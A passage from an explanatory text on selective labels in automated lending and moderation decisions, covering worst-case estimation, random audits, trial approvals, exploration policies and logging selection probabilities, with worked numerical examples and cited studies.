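If κ is 0.1 and η is 0.5, the distance is at most 0.2. The gap κ tends to be smaller when the lender rejects fewer people or has narrower limits. The proof shows only that the model stays within this distance, not that it converges. The stable model may also be worse than the optimal one.

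Nearly correct parameters can still lead to wrong decisions. In the example where everyone repays, suppose the lender knows nothing about rejected applicants and so allows their chance of repayment to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The worst-case method then chooses a θ of about 0.105, which is much closer to the correct value of 0 than B is. But the lender still rejects everyone with x = −1, because their predicted chance of repayment is 47%. The method would choose θ = 0 if the lender knew that both groups had the same chance of repayment.

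#### Results in simulated lending

Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method on simulated loan applicants based on US credit-score data. Each of the 400 rounds had 100,000 applicants, whose credit scores changed in response to the model. Training also penalized the model for giving Black and white applicants different average scores.

The worst-case method had almost the same loss as a model trained on everyone's outcomes and ended closer to the stable model than the other methods did. Adding accepted cases from earlier rounds to the training data made almost no difference. A doubly robust method became unstable, possibly because the strict cut-off left some applicants with no chance of acceptance.

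The main test assumed that the lender knew how quickly the chance of repayment could change between similar applicants. Accepted cases alone can't supply this figure, so the researchers also tried wrong values and an estimate from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants:

| Assumed maximum rate of change | Loss after 400 rounds | Distance from the stable model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% too low | 0.336 | 0.159 |
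| Correct | 0.336 | 0.212 |
| 50% too high | 0.336 | 0.282 |
| Estimated from random acceptances | 0.337 | 0.363 |

The loss barely changed, which suggests that the method tolerates moderate errors in this setting. The smallest distance came from an assumption that was too low, but such an assumption can make the limits exclude the true repayment chance, which voids the guarantee. The simulation also made repayment depend only on recorded features, so it doesn't test whether the method works when unrecorded information affected earlier decisions.

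### Warning signs in the logs

Rising accuracy on approved loans can be a sign of trouble. Suppose the lender has its usual 600 applicants in band A and 400 in a group with a true default rate of 15%. After a run of early defaults, it shuts out the second group:

| | Approves both groups | Approves band A only |
|---|---|---|
| Approved loans that are repaid | 90.7% | 94.5% |
| Right decisions on all applicants | 90.7% | 62.7% |
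| Value to the lender | 628 | 468 |

After the change, the lender can observe only the first row. Its loan book looks better because it has removed a group that was riskier than band A but still profitable.

An evaluator should therefore read accuracy alongside the approval rate and the date of the latest outcome in each group. Several patterns deserve investigation, although each can have an innocent explanation:

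| Pattern in the log | How a loop could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and default rates fall together | The model is shutting out groups it can no longer learn about | The model has become better at spotting bad risks |
| A group has no new outcomes, but the model still declines its members | An old estimate has become permanent | Many past loans support the estimate, and conditions haven't changed |
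| Predicted risk changes for a group with no new outcomes | The model is extrapolating from other groups | The groups really do share the same risk factors |
| Models trained from different starting samples make very different decisions | Early chance results determined which cases produced later data | The samples are too small for any stable estimate |
| Human decisions come from fewer kinds of case each round | Automation is removing the evidence about human skill | The mix of incoming cases has changed |

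*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) explains that a test on a fixed dataset can detect an existing bias, but that only a live or simulated test over time can show how the feedback loop amplifies it. The lender could simulate several rounds of lending and retraining in which the group it has shut out has a true default rate of 15%, and check whether the model ever approves that group again. If it never does, the lender will need outcomes from some of the people it now declines.

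## Random audits and trial approvals

An organisation can collect some of the information its records lack by auditing a random share of automated cases, which means sending them to a human, or by running trial approvals, which means approving a random selection of cases it would otherwise decline. An audit carries less risk because the reviewer can check a case without changing the decision, but it usually produces only another judgement. A trial approval produces a real outcome, but a bad outcome may harm somebody.

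### Auditing automated decisions

Suppose a platform's model decides 9,000 posts without human review. The platform picks 180 of them at random (2%), and its moderators find 9 errors. Each audited post represents 50 posts, so the estimate is 9 × 50 = 450 errors. The usual 95% interval for the error rate is:

5% ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 180) = 5% ± 3.2 percentage points

That is roughly 160 to 740 errors. The formula is crude when the audit finds so few errors. The Wilson interval, which handles small counts better, runs from about 240 to 830. Either way, the platform learns that it has hundreds of errors but can't tell whether it has 300 or 700.

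Precision depends on the number of audits and hardly at all on the number of automated cases. The platform would need about 720 audits to halve the width of the interval. Even if the 180 posts had contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/180, or 1.7%, which is 150 errors.

These intervals account for sampling variation but not for moderators' mistakes. If moderators wrongly object to 2% of correct decisions and miss 20% of errors, an observed error rate of 5% implies a true rate of (5% − 2%)/(80% − 2%) = 3.8%, or about 350 errors. The platform can estimate the moderators' error rates by giving some posts to a second, more experienced reviewer. Neither reviewer should see the model's decision before judging the post.

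Audits can also keep the record of human skill up to date. If the invented lender automates band A, it could send 30 of the 600 applicants to officers each round, record the officers' decisions, and approve all 30 anyway. The reviews would cost 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 units. The officers would want to decline about three of the 30, and the lender would eventually find out whether those three repaid. After ten rounds it would have about 30 such cases. However, officers who know their decisions have no effect may take less care over them.

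### A trial in band B

An audit can't settle the question in band B, where the lender needs to know how often the 300 declined applicants would default. A trial could work as follows:

1. Officers interview every applicant and record their decisions as usual.
2. The lender draws 60 of the 300 declined applicants at random, so each has a 20% chance of selection.
3. It approves all 60 on its ordinary terms, including those who worried the officers most.
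4. It waits for the loans to mature and counts the defaults.

At the true rate of 40%, the lender would expect 24 defaults and 36 repaid loans, so the trial would cost 24 × 3 − 36 = 36 units. Each trial default represents five declined applicants, so the lender would estimate 24 × 5 = 120 defaults among the 300. Adding the 20 defaults among approved applicants gives 140, the true total for the band. This weighting works because the lender chose the trial applicants by lot and knows their probability of selection. The same kind of weighting failed earlier because the officers' reasons for approving people were partly unrecorded.

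The estimate is 40%, with a 95% interval of 28% to 52%. This excludes 25.7%, the rate at which the decision reverses. With 30 approvals, the interval would be about 22% to 58%, which includes 25.7%.

| Trial approvals | Expected cost | Interval if 40% default | Chance that the interval excludes 25.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 22% to 58% | 29% |
| 60 | 36 | 28% to 52% | 65% |
| 120 | 72 | 31% to 49% | About 90% |

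The last column allows for chance variation in the number of defaults. Even if the true rate is 40%, a trial of 60 might produce only 21 defaults, and the interval would then include 25.7%. A lender that wants to be fairly confident of a clear result should plan for about 120 approvals.

Automating band B by mistake would cost 172 units per round more than keeping the officers. If the lender would otherwise have automated the band, even the largest trial in the table would recover its cost within one round. A cautious lender would have kept its officers and avoided the loss without a trial.

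The trial can still be worthwhile for the cautious lender. Suppose it thinks that default rates of 20% and 40% are equally likely. Automation would gain 68 a round at 20% and lose 172 at 40%, so without more evidence the lender keeps the officers. If it runs the trial of 60 loans and automates only when the observed default rate is below 25.7%, it will choose correctly about 87% of the time at a true rate of 20% and 99% of the time at 40%. This is worth roughly 28 units on average in each later round. The trial itself costs 12 on average, after counting the 12 that the loans would earn if only 20% of them defaulted.

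### Why a fixed rule may never learn

Computer scientists call a general version of this problem apple tasting, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced. A learner sorts cases one at a time and finds out whether a case was good only by accepting it, just as a person has to bite into an apple to find out whether it is good. Wrong acceptances and wrong refusals both count as mistakes, but the learner never finds out about the wrong refusals.

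Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, examined how a learner's expected number of mistakes grows with the number of cases, T, when at least one of the rules the learner is considering is always right. Depending on the rules, this number can stay below a constant, grow in proportion to √T, or grow in proportion to T. If the learner saw every answer, only the first and last would be possible, so the √T growth results from missing feedback.

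An example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose applicants come in many kinds, at most one of which repays, and the lender doesn't know which. If it approves each unfamiliar applicant with probability q, it makes at most about qT bad loans over T applicants. It also turns away the good kind about 1/q times before discovering it. Setting q = 1/√T makes these two numbers equal. With 10,000 applicants, the lender would approve 1% and expect up to about 100 mistakes of each type. If it could see whether each declined applicant would have repaid, it would discover the good kind after one wrong refusal.

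Randomness matters because these results cover the worst possible sequence of cases. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) notes that an adversary who knows a deterministic learner's method can simulate the whole process and place good cases where the learner will refuse them. Ordinary loan applicants don't behave like this, but fraudsters who study a bank's rules might. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) considers a learner that can choose the order of the cases, as an organisation with a backlog could.

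Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, studied the problem for lending and similar decisions by simulating a new bank that profits from an applicant whose chance of repayment is at least 70%. The bank first lends only above some credit score, then sets its rule using a model fitted to the repayments. With 10,000 sampled scores, a starting cut-off of 650 or higher led to a nearly worthless rule, and more data from the same applicants would not have helped. Some lower starting cut-offs led to rules close to the best possible.

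They also prove that retraining can fail indefinitely. Suppose the first policy is too strict, and each update is unlikely to accept anyone the previous policy refused. If that chance is at most 1% in each of 20 updates, the policy has at least an 80% chance of still being wrong at the end. The condition holds when a learning method changes its rule only after an error in the training data and there are no such errors. Real loan books nearly always contain some defaults, so a retrained model might loosen its rule by accident. The proof shows that a lender can't rely on retraining to correct a strict rule, but it doesn't show that every fixed cut-off fails.

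One remedy for selective labels is an exploring policy, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. This guarantees overlap, so a bank can use inverse-probability weighting to estimate how any other policy would perform. The bank can still accept everyone who looks safe and randomise only the other decisions, giving those applicants a small chance of acceptance. Nobody is then worse off than under a fixed rule that accepts only applicants who look safe. However, very small chances would still make the estimates unstable.

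### How much to explore, and when to stop

A lender may rationally approve people at an expected loss if the results will improve later decisions. Suppose a new group's repayment rate is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. Under the invented lender's payoffs, each loan earns 0.6 on average if the rate is 90% and loses 1 if it is 50%. The expected loss is 0.2 per loan, so a lender that considers only the next applicant will refuse. Twenty trial loans would lose 4 on average, but the lender would nearly always learn from them which rate is correct. If it is 90%, lending to the next 400 applicants would earn 240 on average.

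Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, worked out the best policy for a group whose members are indistinguishable and whose repayment rate never changes. Let n be the number of outcomes so far, h the share repaid, k the break-even repayment rate, and γ (below 1) the factor by which the lender discounts each later applicant. Both n and h include a starting allowance for what the lender believed beforehand. The value of the best policy is:

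V(n, h) = max{ h − k + γ[ h × V(n + 1, (nh + 1)/(n + 1)) + (1 − h) × V(n + 1, nh/(n + 1)) ], 0 }

h − k is the expected gain from the next loan, with payoffs scaled so that a repayment earns 1 − k and a default loses k. The part in square brackets is the expected value of continuing after a repayment or a default, and the zero is the value of stopping. Because the future value can't be negative, the lender may continue even when h is below k. Wei proves that the cut-off for h starts low and rises towards k as outcomes accumulate.

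This policy needs no random choices, but once it stops lending to a group it never starts again. A run of early defaults, as in the earlier example, can therefore shut out a group that would have been profitable. Under Wei's assumptions that risk is worth taking, but the policy is a poor guide if the group's repayment rate can improve later. When the lender values applicants in the distant future as much as current ones, Wei finds that the lender should always keep some chance of acceptance, but this result does not determine how large that chance should be.

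Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, limit how often a lender explores and how far below its cut-off it goes. The lender accepts everyone above the cut-off, accepts people just below it with a small probability, and refuses everyone below a second, lower limit. It sets that limit using percentiles of the estimated scores of people who would default. The limit is as far below a chosen reference percentile as the cut-off is above it. For example, if the cut-off is at the 80th percentile and the reference point is the 60th, the limit is at the 40th. Moving the reference point to the 70th percentile would raise the limit to the 60th and reduce the risk.

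Yang and colleagues prove that the lender's estimates still converge to the truth, even though it never sees outcomes for the lowest scores. The proof assumes that each group's scores have a single peak and that only one feature of the distribution, such as its centre, is unknown. It also requires the cut-off to stay between the reference points for people who would default and people who would repay. The lender is in effect extrapolating to the lowest scores from an assumed shape. If that shape is wrong, the trial loans would not reveal the mistake.

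They also consider a cheaper trial, such as a small loan before a large one. They find that full trials correct the estimates faster but, under certain conditions, cost more. If the invented lender made its 60 trial loans at a tenth of the usual size, the expected cost would fall from 36 to 3.6, assuming the default rate stayed the same. The rate might differ, since a person who can repay a small loan may be unable to repay a large one. If only 20% defaulted on the small loans, the lender would wrongly conclude that it should automate band B. It would need to make some full-size loans to compare the two rates.

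### Reserving human reviews for learning

When human reviewers are scarce, an organisation has to choose between the reviews that prevent the most harm today and those that teach it the most. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. In the paper's model, an algorithm decides whether each post stays up, whether to add it to a review queue, and which queued post a human should see next. The algorithm gets a label for a post only if a human reviews it.

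If the typical harm of each type of post is known, a sensible rule is to queue a post for review when the expected harm from a wrong decision outweighs the delay it would cause to other posts. Lykouris and Weng show that a common approach for when harm is unknown can fail completely. This approach uses a high estimate for unfamiliar types, so that they get reviewed until the estimate becomes more certain.

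In one example, half of all text posts and 95% of videos are harmful. Text posts stay in circulation 96 times as long, so a wrong decision about one does more damage. Reviewers work on the longest queue, which is always the one for text. Over T periods, the probability that nobody reviews a video is at least 1 − 2/T. Without labels for videos, the algorithm treats their expected harm as zero and leaves them all up.

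Their solution is a separate queue for posts whose type the algorithm cannot yet classify with confidence. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one at a time, so it can't use up their capacity. The extra loss from not knowing how harmful each type is then shrinks towards zero as T grows. The proof assumes reviewers always recognise a post's true harm, which is doubtful for hate speech and similar categories.

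A random audit can find errors that a review of the most uncertain posts would miss. If the algorithm is confident about a type of post but wrong because users' behaviour has changed, those posts will not be sent for uncertainty review. A random audit includes them in proportion to their numbers.

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study a model that can pay for an expert's answer and then correct it. For example, a forecaster who tracks changes in temperature well but always predicts too high becomes useful once the model learns to subtract the error. The model's first corrections are poor, so the expert can seem not to be worth the fee. If the model then stops consulting the expert, it also stops learning how to correct that expert's answers. The proposed method allows for these early errors when deciding whether to consult the expert again. On four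 test datasets, it had a lower total cost, including the experts' fees, than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

For audits, this is another reason not to abandon human review after a few disappointing results. It doesn't help with declined loans. Montreuil and colleagues assume that the outcome becomes known in every round, whether or not the model queries an expert, and that the query doesn't affect the outcome. Both assumptions hold for tomorrow's temperature, but the first fails for a declined loan because the lender doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid.

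### Who bears the cost of exploring

Sometimes the stricter action, rather than the lenient one, reveals the outcome. One organisation may also pay for information that benefits another.

| Setting | Trial that reveals the outcome | Who may bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approve a loan | The lender, and the borrower who defaults |
| Pretrial release | Release a defendant | Victims of any new crime, and the court |
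| Medical testing | Order a test | Whoever pays for it, and the patient if it is invasive |
| Child-welfare hotline | Investigate a report | The family |
| Fraud alerts | Let a payment go ahead | The cardholder or the bank |

In the band B trial, the 36 units include only the lender's losses. About 24 borrowers would default, and they might end up with debts and a damaged credit record. Wei mentions that a fuller calculation could include damage to creditworthiness. The lender could tell applicants about the trial, cap the size of the loans, or agree not to report defaults to credit bureaus. Each of these changes might affect who accepts or repays the loan, so the lender would have to consider whether the results still apply to ordinary loans.

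Detaining people at random is unacceptable because it takes away their liberty without a reason that applies to them. It would also give the court no new outcome data, because the court observes outcomes only for people it releases.

Random release benefits the defendant and puts others at risk. Kilbertus and colleagues reject deciding every defendant's release by coin flip. A more defensible design would cover only people close to the existing line between detention and release, exclude those charged with serious violence, and let the judge refuse. Courts that assign cases to judges at random already expose similar defendants to different chances of release, but nobody designed that variation as an experiment on defendants. A court can avoid randomising release by randomising something less serious. The Dane County trial varied only whether the judge saw the advice.

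Random review is usually the easiest to justify. An audited applicant may wait longer for an answer, but the reviewer can correct a mistake. If reviewers can only overturn refusals, the audit makes nobody's outcome worse. Random review is harder to justify at a hotline if it means visiting a family that nobody had reason to investigate. The hotline could instead ask a second screener to reread the report, which intrudes on nobody but provides only a judgement.

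Trial approvals are hard to make fair between applicants. Wei points out that early applicants get the benefit of the doubt, while equally qualified people who apply later face a stricter rule. A lottery gives everyone in a group the same chance of approval, but it approves some applicants and rejects identical ones. An organisation should also check whether its trials mainly involve one social group, because that group would bear most of the defaults, even though it may gain access to loans.

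### What to log

The most important entry in the log is the selection probability, the chance a case had of getting the audit or trial when the organisation made the draw. Suppose the platform with 9,000 automated posts considers 1,000 of them borderline and audits 10% of those, but only 1% of the other 8,000. Moderators find 8 errors among the 100 borderline posts they audit and 1 among the 80 others. Dividing each count by its selection probability gives the correct estimate, 8/0.10 + 1/0.01 = 180 errors. Without the probabilities, an analyst would see 9 errors in 180 audits, a rate of 5%, and estimate 450 errors across the 9,000 posts.

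Nobody can reliably reconstruct these probabilities later, because organisations change their thresholds and audit rates. For each eligible case, including those not selected, the log should contain:

- the selection probability, the result of the draw and the version of the policy in force
- the recorded features as they stood at the time
- the model's shadow prediction and the human's decision, with a note of whether the human had seen the prediction
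- what actually happened to the case, including any override of the draw
- the outcome and the date it became known, with "not observed" as a separate value

Suppose officers override the trial and veto the ten applicants who worry them most, seven of whom would have defaulted. The remaining 50 loans produce 17 defaults, or 34%, with an interval of 21% to 47%. The interval now includes 25.7%, and the result describes only applicants the officers were willing to approve. If the lender logs the vetoes, it can at least calculate that between 17 and 27 of the 60 applicants would have defaulted, or 28% to 45%, before allowing for sampling error.

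A fixed schedule, such as approving every fifth applicant the officer would refuse, can also give every kind of case a chance of approval, as Kilbertus and colleagues note. But staff who know the schedule might move an applicant they sympathize with into a position due for approval. A random draw made after the officer records a decision is harder to manipulate.

The final calculation can be more precise if it uses the share of applicants actually approved instead of the planned probability. Narita, Yasui and Yata (2019), in *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, prove that in large samples, weights based on estimated selection probabilities give more precise results than weights based on the true ones. Suppose the lender gave each of the 300 declined applicants an independent 20% chance of approval and happened to approve 54, of whom 22 defaulted. The planned probability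 gives an estimate of 22/0.20 = 110 defaults among the 300. The actual share approved, 18%, gives 22/0.18 ≈ 122, which corrects for approving fewer than the expected 60.

Narita and colleagues tested this on advertising data from CyberAgent, a Japanese company whose algorithm chose the design of each advertisement. Using the estimated probabilities, they got narrower confidence intervals and predicted that a better choice of designs would raise the click rate by 10–15%. Their result requires overlap and estimated probabilities that become accurate as the data grow. The selection probabilities could change from one batch to the next, so the analysis treats the batch as a recorded feature. A lender could not make this adjustment if it changed its trial rate halfway through and didn't record when.
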